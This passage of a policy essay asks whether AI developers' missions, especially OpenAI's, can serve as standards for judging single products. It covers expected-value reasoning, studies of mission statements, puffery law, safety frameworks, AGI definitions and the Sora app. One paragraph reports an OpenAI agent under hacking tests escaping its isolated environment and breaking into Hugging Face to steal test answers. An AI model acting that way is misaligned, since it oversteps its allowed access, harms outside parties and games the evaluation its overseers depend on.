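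Developers do better on safety testing. Under their safety frameworks, they check for danger before benefit, as the FDA does in phase 1, though OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy in 2025 shows that the checks can be too narrow. But developers have no equivalent of the docking test. A phase 1 trial has to yield enough information to design phase 2, whereas an app could teach its developer nothing, lose money and leave the public no better prepared for stronger AI without counting as a failed stage under Altman's principles.

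OpenAI's SSC can also stop a release. Achiam says that its directors can consider only the mission when they decide what the company releases, and Kwon adds that their legal duty, as members of the nonprofit's board, is to do whatever furthers the mission. They belong to the organisation whose releases they judge, so they are closer to Cooper's senior managers than to the FDA. The arrangement is also a problem for the view that the mission applies only to the programme as a whole, because OpenAI has told the public that a committee judges individual releases by the mission alone. The committee could do that without requiring each product to achieve the mission, but it would have to ask what each product contributes to it.

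The comparison with medicine is most uncomfortable when it comes to limiting harm. A new drug first goes to a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to take part in an experiment. A new chatbot model may reach hundreds of millions of people within days, including children, and most of them think of it as a finished product. Some people it affects never chose to use it, such as a woman whose former boyfriend puts her face in a fake video. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners was much closer to a phased trial. Altman promises to minimise harm, including "local harms", but doesn't say how much harm would be unacceptable.

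The limit should depend on the hazard. Three phases of trials would be silly for a spelling checker, and most AI products are closer to a spelling checker than to an untested cancer drug. But a developer that says it is building something dangerous, as Anthropic does, can't defend itself by saying it sells ordinary software.

AI products also differ from the other examples in that they can be worth having, and worth selling, for their own sake. A healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial gets no medical benefit from it, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to understand a lease has gained something even if AGI never arrives, so the chatbot hardly needs to be justified as a stage. But commercial value also creates a temptation. NASA had no commercial reason to go on flying Gemini instead of Apollo, while a developer with a profitable interim system has a reason to keep selling it, and to keep calling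 it a stage, long after it has stopped contributing to the wider programme. The FDA's rules against selling an experimental drug and prolonging a trial remove that temptation. Tesla's plan didn't remove it, but did at least name the cars that were supposed to come next.

The literal version of the position, that only the whole programme can be judged, would also delay judgement until it was too late to stop. OpenAI's programme will be complete when AGI exists and has either benefited humanity or failed to. NASA could tell whether Gemini was going well before any Moon landing, and it could have changed course if docking had proved impossible. The staging argument is right that an early product should not have to fulfil the mission on its own, but anyone who relies on it has to accept some standard that the product could fail today.

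### The value of a release

The staging argument amounts to a formula, in which the change in the chance of success is the product's contribution:

*Value of a release = direct effect + (change in the chance of success × value of success)*

The direct effect is all the ways the product helps or harms people now, apart from any influence on the mission. The value of success is how much better the world would be if the mission succeeded than if it failed. Economists call this kind of sum an expected value.

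Suppose that success is worth 1,000,000 units and that a video app does direct harm of 500 units, through wasted time and some cruel fakes. The numbers are invented, but they show how the sum behaves:

| Change in the chance of success | Change × value of success | Value of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Up 0.1 percentage points | +1,000 | +500 |
| Up 0.05 percentage points | +500 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | −500 |
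| Down 0.05 percentage points | −500 | −1,000 |
| Down 0.1 percentage points | −1,000 | −1,500 |

The app breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, and its loss doubles if it lowers the chance by the same amount. A defender might think that the app's revenue will pay for safety research and raise the chance by 0.1 points. A critic might think that the app will provoke rivals into hurrying and lower the chance by 0.1 points. Neither opinion is foolish. The two agree completely about the harm to users, but their verdicts differ by 2,000 units, four times that harm.

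By the same reasoning, a product that everybody likes can count as harmful. If a free tutoring app does 500 units of direct good but lowers the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, its value is −500. Critics can therefore object to any product, and developers can excuse any product, if they are free to choose the figure for its effect on the chance of success.

Raising the stakes makes this worse. If success were worth a billion units instead of a million, a rise of 0.00005 percentage points in the chance of success would cancel out the harm done by the video app. The more a developer believes its mission matters, the smaller the contribution it needs to claim, and the harder that claim is to disprove. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you trust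 him, he can promise enough to make handing it over look like a good bet.

The formula may still be right. If a release raised the chance of a good future by one in 2,000, that would be a very good reason to go ahead. But nobody can observe a change that small. If the chance of success is about 50%, a conventional experiment to detect a rise of 0.05 percentage points would need roughly 16 million histories with the release and as many without it, and there is only one history. Any figure is therefore a judgement, so it matters who makes it and what they stand to gain.

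Governments face a milder form of this problem with large public projects, whose managers tend to be optimistic about them. In Britain, reviewers examine a project at key decision points and give the official in charge "independent guidance", as the government's *Gate 4 Review* calls it. For major projects, the Treasury also sees the results. An AI developer could similarly ask several people with no shares in the company, including some who think it should slow down, to estimate a product's contribution before the launch. They couldn't measure 0.05 points either, but they might reveal that only people with a stake in the company believe in the rise, or that informed people disagree about whether the change is up or down. In that case the second half of the formula gives no usable answer, and the direct effect is the better guide.

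A developer's figures must also be consistent with each other. If it believes its mission already has a 60% chance of success, its future releases can add at most 40 percentage points in total. If it credits each of its next fifty products with one point, the total is 50, which is too high unless it also expects other events to reduce the chance.

In medicine, a drug company can't justify a reckless dose by multiplying a small chance of a cure by the number of patients in the world, because researchers have to protect the volunteers whatever the cure might be worth. The same rule for AI would mean first deciding whether a product's harm to users and bystanders is acceptable, and only then counting its contribution to the mission. A developer could still release a frivolous app to pay for research, but it couldn't defend an app that seriously injures people by pointing to the benefits of AGI.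 Some people who believe humanity's survival is at stake will find this too strict, and in an extreme case they may be right. But a developer that wants an exception is asking other people to bear a definite harm for an uncertain benefit, and it should not be the only one to estimate that benefit.

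## The case for judging products by other standards

If a product's contribution to the mission counts only once its harm is acceptable, one may fairly ask why the mission should count at all. People judge a toaster by whether it makes toast, whether it is safe and whether the company honours the guarantee, not by whether it advances the manufacturer's purpose. Some people would judge AI products the same way, by the harm they do, by the law and by the specific promises their developers have made.

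Judging the Sora app by other standards would mean asking how often people use it to fake videos of others without consent, how quickly OpenAI takes those videos down, whether any of this is illegal, and whether OpenAI follows its own product policy. An investigator with access to the records could answer most of these questions within months of the launch, without an opinion about AGI.

### Why a mission makes a poor yardstick

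OpenAI's mission doesn't name a measure, a baseline or a date. A company's promise to halve its 2020 emissions by 2030 has all three, so anyone can check whether the company has failed. If a chatbot helped 300 million people write letters and made 50,000 people lonelier, no one could show that it failed OpenAI's mission, because the main benefits may not arrive until 2040. Nor could anyone show that it succeeded, because OpenAI has never said how much benefit is enough, or compared with what.

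A broad mission can excuse business decisions as easily as products. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman uses the principles of April 2026 to justify choices he admits look "weird". For example, he uses the principle of universal prosperity to explain buying enormous amounts of computing power on fairly modest revenue. Under democratization, he leaves out the possibility of many competing companies, so OpenAI can remain a central provider and still say it is spreading power. If OpenAI had bought fewer chips and released its models more slowly, Altman could have cited resilience to justify that.

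Judging products by the mission could even make judgement worse, because people may forgive harm when they approve of the goal. Most of us think better of a driver who was speeding to get a patient to hospital than of one who was late for lunch, but we can check whether there was a patient in the car. Nobody can yet check whether a developer is on its way to benefiting humanity. If people excuse an AI company for something they would condemn in a casino, because the company means well, they are giving it credit for a result it hasn't achieved.

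### Whether statements of purpose predict conduct

Some leniency would be reasonable if companies with admirable purposes usually behaved better than others. Most of the research, however, is about whether they make more money. Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011), in *Looking for the value of mission statements*, combined twenty years of studies on mission statements and financial performance. Some of those studies found significant benefits, others found no relationship, and a few found a small negative effect. The combined results were mixed.

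A later review by the marketing professors Vikas Mittal and Shrihari Sridhar was more negative. As Rice Business summarises it, one study of 59 large companies found that those with a mission statement were no more profitable than those without. A study of 136 large Canadian companies found no correlation with return on assets, and a meta-analysis covering 1,945 companies and managers also found a correlation of statistically zero. Braun, Wesche and colleagues looked beyond profit in *Effectiveness of mission statements in organizations* and concluded that a statement's effects depend on how the organisation develops and words it, and on how people receive it.

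Profit is a poor test of an AI developer's mission, since a developer could benefit humanity and still go bankrupt. Research on conduct is more useful, and much of it concerns a statement published in August 2019 by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In it, 181 of them committed their companies to "deliver value" to customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The association had held since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders.

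Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked whether the signatories lived up to this. They compared 141 listed companies that had signed with 3,961 that had not, weighting the second group to resemble the first in size, profitability, growth and other financial characteristics. They counted penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal law in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have at least one violation. About 54% of all the companies had one in a given year, so roughly 65% of signatories had one, compared with 44% of the others. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signing did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

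The comparison is imperfect because a company that runs more factories will probably see more inspectors, and weighting by financial characteristics can't remove every difference of that kind. The researchers found no significant gap in the most serious cases they examined, such as large settlements over wages or discrimination, and they warn that any improvement might take longer to appear. But they found no evidence that companies that signed behaved better, and one reason may be that signing required so little of them. They cite the law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing.

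The same study gives some support to the worry about leniency. The signatories received higher commercial ratings for social responsibility than comparable companies, even though the signatories broke the law more often. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had earlier found that such ratings rise with how much a company voluntarily discloses and do not correlate with its record of obeying the law.

Some evidence points the other way. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. That decision was unusually visible, and a public statement may have more influence when customers and journalists are watching. If so, a statement could matter more for a high-profile product launch than for warehouse safety, though one small difference is weak evidence.

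These findings don't carry over easily to single products. The studies compare companies and don't test whether a product fits its maker's mission. A company that underpays its cleaners may still sell an excellent medicine. Signing a joint declaration is also a weaker commitment than writing a purpose into a certificate of incorporation, as Anthropic has, or promising two attorneys general to keep to it, as OpenAI has. The research is a good reason not to trust a chatbot merely because its developer has a noble purpose, but it can't show that any particular chatbot is bad.

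It also doesn't show that a mission is useless as a standard. Wedding vows don't predict very well who will be faithful, but it is still fair to complain when a spouse breaks them, because both people know what would break them. AI developers' promises are closer to a vow to make the world happier, which would be much harder to break.

### The puffery rule

Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that there is little point in a company making commitments if nobody can hold it to them. American courts mostly refuse to hold companies to vague commitments. They treat general boasts and ideals as puffery, meaning statements too broad or subjective for a reasonable person to rely on as fact. Someone who sues a company for deception has to point to a more definite claim.

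In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard after an investigation found that he had broken its code of conduct, which the company had publicly promoted. The share price fell and a pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors about its ethics. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the claim, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't imply that everyone in the company always lives up to them.

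By the same reasoning, a ChatGPT subscriber could hardly win a case by arguing that OpenAI had failed to benefit all of humanity. The subscriber would have a much better chance if OpenAI had falsely claimed to have tested a model for a certain danger, because that is a statement of fact. The rule therefore supports judging products by specific commitments, but it determines only what counts as deception in court. Newspapers and customers can still criticise a company for betraying its ideals, and charity law treats OpenAI's mission as much more than a boast.

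### Regulators at work in 2026

In 2026, public authorities took up several complaints against AI developers without needing to interpret a mission statement. In July, OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent could hack when the agent escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

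On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman about the incident, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and that its "dangerous products" put their citizens at risk. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop prompting models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it had such tests under control. They did not mention OpenAI's mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained OpenAI's promises about the mission, were not among the fifteen.

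The letter contains allegations and demands that no court has ruled on. It also goes further than product standards usually do, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. Anyone who waited for a release before asking about safety would have missed what happened.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a similar approach. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. To prove deception, it needs a claim definite enough to be misleading, but a practice can be unfair even if the company has promised nothing.

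California gives developers' own promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage risks, as CIO Dive explains. A developer that then fails to follow its published framework can face penalties, according to Not For Private Gain. The developer still decides much of what to promise, but it can no longer treat the promise as an aspiration. Critics can also apply the law to a single release, and some have claimed that OpenAI broke it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

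These standards leave gaps. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely user into a delusion. Consumer law may cover that user, but legislators usually write laws after a harm has become familiar, and AI developers keep releasing products that can cause new ones. A video feed that harms nobody, breaks no law and violates no promise would meet every standard, however pointless it was. People who favour this approach can accept that result, because they would consider a pointless app the company's own business, like any other pointless product.

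### Who writes the specific commitments

The obvious reply is that the developer writes its safety framework too, and can rewrite it. OpenAI now has two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy on the most severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the document it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one "a watered-down version" of the older. The documents themselves give a more mixed picture:

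| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| Most dangerous capabilities | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No rule on halting development; OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
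| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, and the most dangerous models during development | Covers them in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight |
| Manipulation of the public | Not covered | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will bring in testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
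| Role under SB 53 | None stated | OpenAI's official framework |

The critics are right that the newer document, which the law enforces, omits the older framework's promise to stop development, and this is the most important difference between the two. Both documents describe, in almost the same words, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the older framework, OpenAI must stop developing such a model until it has worked out suitable safeguards. Under the newer one, it only assigns the model to "Tier 3" and assesses the risk.

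Some of the other losses are smaller than they look. OpenAI's promise to use outside testers already had many conditions in 2025. Not For Private Gain also objects that the newer framework gives less responsibility to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that reviews the evidence on each model. But under the older framework, the chief executive could already overrule the group or decide without it. Meanwhile, the newer framework counts much smaller disasters as severe, and OpenAI must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days.

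OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document only applies parts of it to legal requirements. By this account, OpenAI has weakened nothing, because both sets of rules apply. That answer is fair as long as OpenAI follows the framework, which is voluntary. But the framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, stays more careful than the rival and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

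The promise to stop was soon tested. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest training run, and new monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

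OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra as its first Critical model. The framework still contained no safeguards for that level, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising them. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

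It is debatable whether OpenAI broke its promise. It had promised to halt until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and it could argue that its August post did so. But the promise at least gives people a definite sentence to argue about, which the mission does not. However, OpenAI was writing the standard for Astra while it was building Astra. The standard may still be strict, but other people should not have to take that on trust.

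### Judging a rewrite

A developer should change its rules when it learns something new, so a rewrite isn't bad in itself. To judge whether a rewrite is an improvement, people need some idea of what the rules are for. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, manipulation appeared in the framework written for regulators.

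If a framework is meant to prevent sudden mass death, removing persuasion was sensible, because it let OpenAI's safety staff concentrate on pathogens and hacking. If it is meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, the removal looks like a mistake, since a company or government that could manipulate whole populations might keep most of the benefits for itself. Both readings fit the text of the rules equally well. OpenAI opens both frameworks by restating its mission, which suggests that the company also thinks its rules need a purpose.

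But the standard doesn't have to be the developer's mission. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version "clearly better" than its predecessor, partly because it dealt with models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company. It still called the framework "totally inadequate" on that danger. Anyone who wants to avoid a catastrophe can follow that reasoning, whatever they think of OpenAI's purpose. Public safety is a good reason for a rule, and regulators routinely use it.

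Safety can't be the only purpose, however. A framework that forbade every release would prevent a lot of harm, but few people would call it the best one, because it would also prevent the benefits. Once benefits count, someone has to decide whose benefits matter and how much risk they justify. Legislators can decide that for a whole industry. Where they haven't, critics may do better to start from the developer's mission than from their own view of the public good, because the developer has already agreed that everyone's benefit counts.

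## Whether a mission about AGI covers systems that fall short of it

OpenAI has committed to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but that commitment may not extend to less capable systems such as chatbots. A defender of the Sora app could point out that the Charter reserves the term "AGI" for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a video generator plainly doesn't do. If the mission covers only AGI, it doesn't apply to the app, and critics who cite it are using the wrong standard.

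### The literal and the broad reading

A good reason to take the AGI threshold literally is that it keeps attention on the systems that matter most. In 2023 Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They were writing about superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, but the same reasoning applies to a mission. If critics invoke the mission against every minor product, such as a photo filter, people may stop listening before a more important system is released.

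But even on the literal reading, the mission applies to what OpenAI does before AGI exists. OpenAI has promised to *ensure* an outcome, and people ensure an outcome by what they do beforehand. A builder's promise of a safe bridge, for example, covers the steel used to build it. So the literal reading rules out criticizing a product for not benefiting humanity by itself, but not for making a good outcome from AGI less likely. And if ChatGPT falls outside the mission, Altman can't count it among the mission's most direct fulfilments.

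The Charter favours a broader reading. Besides the pledge on harmful uses of "AI or AGI", OpenAI promises public goods that help society "navigate the path to AGI". It also says that, where AI affects society before AGI, it will try to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise". This implies that in 2018 OpenAI thought some work on weaker systems would be aligned with its mission and some would not. OpenAI didn't promise to avoid work that wasn't aligned, so the Charter's statement about where it will lead doesn't rule out a video app. But a critic can fairly ask how making videos is aligned with the mission.

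OpenAI's staff did not always keep to the threshold either. The month OpenAI published the Charter, Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, told Congress that OpenAI's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity. He may only have been avoiding jargon, though OpenAI's tax return for that year also used a broader term, "digital intelligence". OpenAI's later *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. A model that can prove theorems but can't run a warehouse might meet this definition but not the Charter's.

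Anthropic's commitment to "advanced AI" covers systems that fall short of AGI, but Anthropic could still postpone judgement. The later certificates that Willison found give the goal as humanity's "long term benefit", which may take decades to appear. But they also require Anthropic to develop AI "responsibly", and people can ask on the day of a launch whether it has done so.

### AGI as a sudden moment or one point in a series

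How much the AGI threshold matters depends on whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as just one in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

On the sudden view, systems before AGI have little effect on the world, good or bad, so the developer of AGI has to handle a dangerous system without having handled anything close to it. The developer can only prepare by rehearsing on weaker systems. OpenAI concludes that safety lessons would then come from treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and says it followed this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2. Altman now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but that doesn't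 show the rehearsal was pointless, just as the absence of a fire doesn't make a fire drill a mistake. Anyone who holds the sudden view should judge a release by how well the developer rehearsed, even if the product itself can do little.

On the gradual view, the system just below AGI does almost as much good and harm as AGI itself, so it would be odd for a mission to cover one and ignore the other. The same is true of the system before that. Most importantly, OpenAI believes that a developer makes each system safe by learning from the one before. If so, the safety of AGI depends on lessons from the whole series of earlier systems, and each release is part of how OpenAI ensures that AGI benefits humanity.

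Under this argument, some releases can still matter more than others. Even without a sharp cutoff, GPT-2 may matter to the mission far less than OpenAI's latest model. Some products may not belong to the series at all. For example, a developer that adds a shopping button to an old model probably learns little about how to make the next one safe.

Neither view supports the claim that it is too early to judge a release. To reach that conclusion, a developer has to combine the sudden view's premise that today's systems don't count yet with the gradual view's premise that they need no special caution. The developer then avoids both practicing that caution and taking responsibility for what its products do now.

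Critics doubt that the gradual view justifies as much confidence as OpenAI draws from it. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that "continuous" progress is progress that follows the existing trend, which may be very fast. OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and thinks it will probably change the world more than the world has changed since the 1500s. Predicting such a change wouldn't make it manageable. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that when growth is exponential, people who wait for visible effects before responding will respond too late.

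Measurements of how fast AI models are improving give this objection some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. A developer that spends a year studying how people use one model may by then be releasing another with ten times the horizon. The lessons may still apply, but the steps between models in the series are large.

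OpenAI seems to accept that caution may have to increase sharply at some point. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company asks whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement, or AI that can build better versions of itself. Such a threshold fits the gradual view, but it is based on danger, and a system might cross it before it could do most people's jobs.

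### Whether today's systems are still interim

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived, though he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). If he is right, even a literal reading of the mission covers OpenAI's best model. The Charter's definition of AGI has three parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

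The systems must be "highly autonomous". Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of any public model, at a 50% success rate, at 27 hours, more than three working days. An employee who could work that long without help would count as independent, though one who failed half the time would need a good deal of checking. Horizons look shorter in developers' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Models now work alone for long stretches, mostly on projects that people set up and check.

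They must also "outperform humans", which they clearly do in parts of mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and said that the proof uses a completely new construction. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

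Models do worse on tasks when a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions that performance "drops substantially" when reviewers score the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm. Much paid work can't be checked by a computer either. For example, no program can certify that a lawyer gave a client good advice.

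The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is "most economically valuable work". METR's tasks are largely about software, and proving a conjecture is no evidence that AI can nurse a patient or mend a roof. The Charter doesn't limit the definition to desk work. Suppose, with invented figures, that manual work makes up 45% of all paid work by value. A system that could do none of it would have to outperform people at more than 50 of the remaining 55 points, or about 91% of non-manual work. The Charter does refer to "systems" in the plural, so a coding agent, a tax agent and a warehouse robot might qualify together. The definition would be easier to meet on that reading, but someone would still have to add up the value of the work in which those systems outperform people.

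Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress don't think AI has overtaken people in AI research, which is only one occupation and the one developers know best. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers working without AI.

By the Charter's definition, today's systems are probably still interim, mainly because they lack breadth. That may change soon, and better measurement is unlikely to alter the outlook much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the current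 pace, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

### Who decides when AGI has arrived

The Charter doesn't name anyone to decide when a system has met its definition. For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, came closest to filling that gap. Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019 to its apparent end. Because money depended on the clause, the companies needed a more concrete definition than the Charter's. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

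A profit threshold of $100 billion is a poor definition of AGI for the mission. A company might earn that much from advertising in a video feed without its AI outperforming people at any task, and a system that cured diseases would never count if the company sold the treatments at cost.

Both companies also had a stake in when AGI was declared. OpenAI stood to regain control of its technology by announcing AGI early, and Microsoft had reason to slow the process down, according to the news article *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI and receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever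 came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. OpenAI's announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would use. The panel could have decided whether AGI had been reached for the purposes of this agreement, but it had no authority over OpenAI's mission.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his five principles, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI's summary left some doubt because it didn't mention the panel or the research methods, but Brockman resolved most of it in September. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras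 Tour* (2026), when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

If AGI is now a mission concept, it matters more that nobody outside OpenAI has the job of deciding whether it has been reached. OpenAI can attract customers by saying that AGI is here, or put off awkward questions about its mission by saying that AGI is still to come. Brockman has given only a personal opinion, not a formal declaration, so the company can still say either. Outsiders can't make it choose, but they can refuse to accept its defence that AGI is still to come if it advertises that AGI is here.

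### What is still too early to judge

It is too early to say whether AGI has benefited all of humanity, so neither a critic nor a company can yet judge whether the mission has succeeded. Even if Astra is AGI, people have had it for only three months, and nobody knows whether its benefits will reach people in poor countries or stay with shareholders.

But a developer can't use that uncertainty to put off every question about a release. Astra is either AGI or one of the last systems before it, so its release is relevant to the mission either way. People can already ask whether OpenAI tested it properly, who has access to it, and what OpenAI has learned from earlier models.

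By contrast, nobody thought the Sora app was AGI, and its defenders have relied on AGI not having arrived yet. If Brockman is right, they can no longer call the app a step towards AGI. They would have to show that it helps make AGI safe or spread its benefits. Most often, they say it helps by providing money.

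## Whether money earned by products counts as serving the mission

If earning money counts as serving the mission, a product can serve it without having anything to do with AGI. For example, a developer could sell umbrellas and spend the profit on research. The claim that a product serves the mission by making money is easier to check than most claims about benefiting humanity, because a business keeps accounts. The Sora app is a good first case to check, because OpenAI announced its closure within six months of launching it.

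### The Sora app

OpenAI launched the app on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description to get a short video, which could include themselves and their friends, and scrolled through other people's videos in a feed much like TikTok's. The next day, O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* that the company was already nervous about the app. In his launch post, *Sora 2*, Altman admitted to "some trepidation". He could imagine people using the app for bullying, or everyone ending up in a "slop feed" that an algorithm had tuned to keep them watching.

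He also set a test for the app. Most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than if they had never used Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service. This is close to a stage test, and much more definite than anything in OpenAI's mission, because it has a measure, a period and a consequence. But it covered only users, so it would not have counted the views of a woman whose face appeared in someone else's fake video. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* points out that Altman promised in the same post to help people who "truly just want to doom scroll", which gave him some leeway by shifting responsibility to those users.

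Some OpenAI researchers were uneasy about the release. TechCrunch reported the day after the launch that John Hallman, who worked on training the company's models, had felt some concern when he learned of it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, thought it too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of other social media. Both praised the team, and their worries were about feeds and fake videos. Complaints about the mission came mostly from people outside the company.

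Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* collected complaints about OpenAI's video app. One post contrasted Altman's talk of needing trillions of dollars to cure cancer with his launch of "AI slop videos" two weeks later. Altman answered that OpenAI did "mostly need the capital" to build AI "that can do science", and that almost all of its research effort went into AGI. He added that it was also nice to show people new technology along the way, make them smile "and hopefully make some money given all that ...". He claimed only that the science needed capital and that the app might bring in some of it, which is less than his critics and defenders sometimes suppose.

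OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that users peaked at about one million and then dropped to about 500,000, while the app cost OpenAI around $1 million a day. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app.

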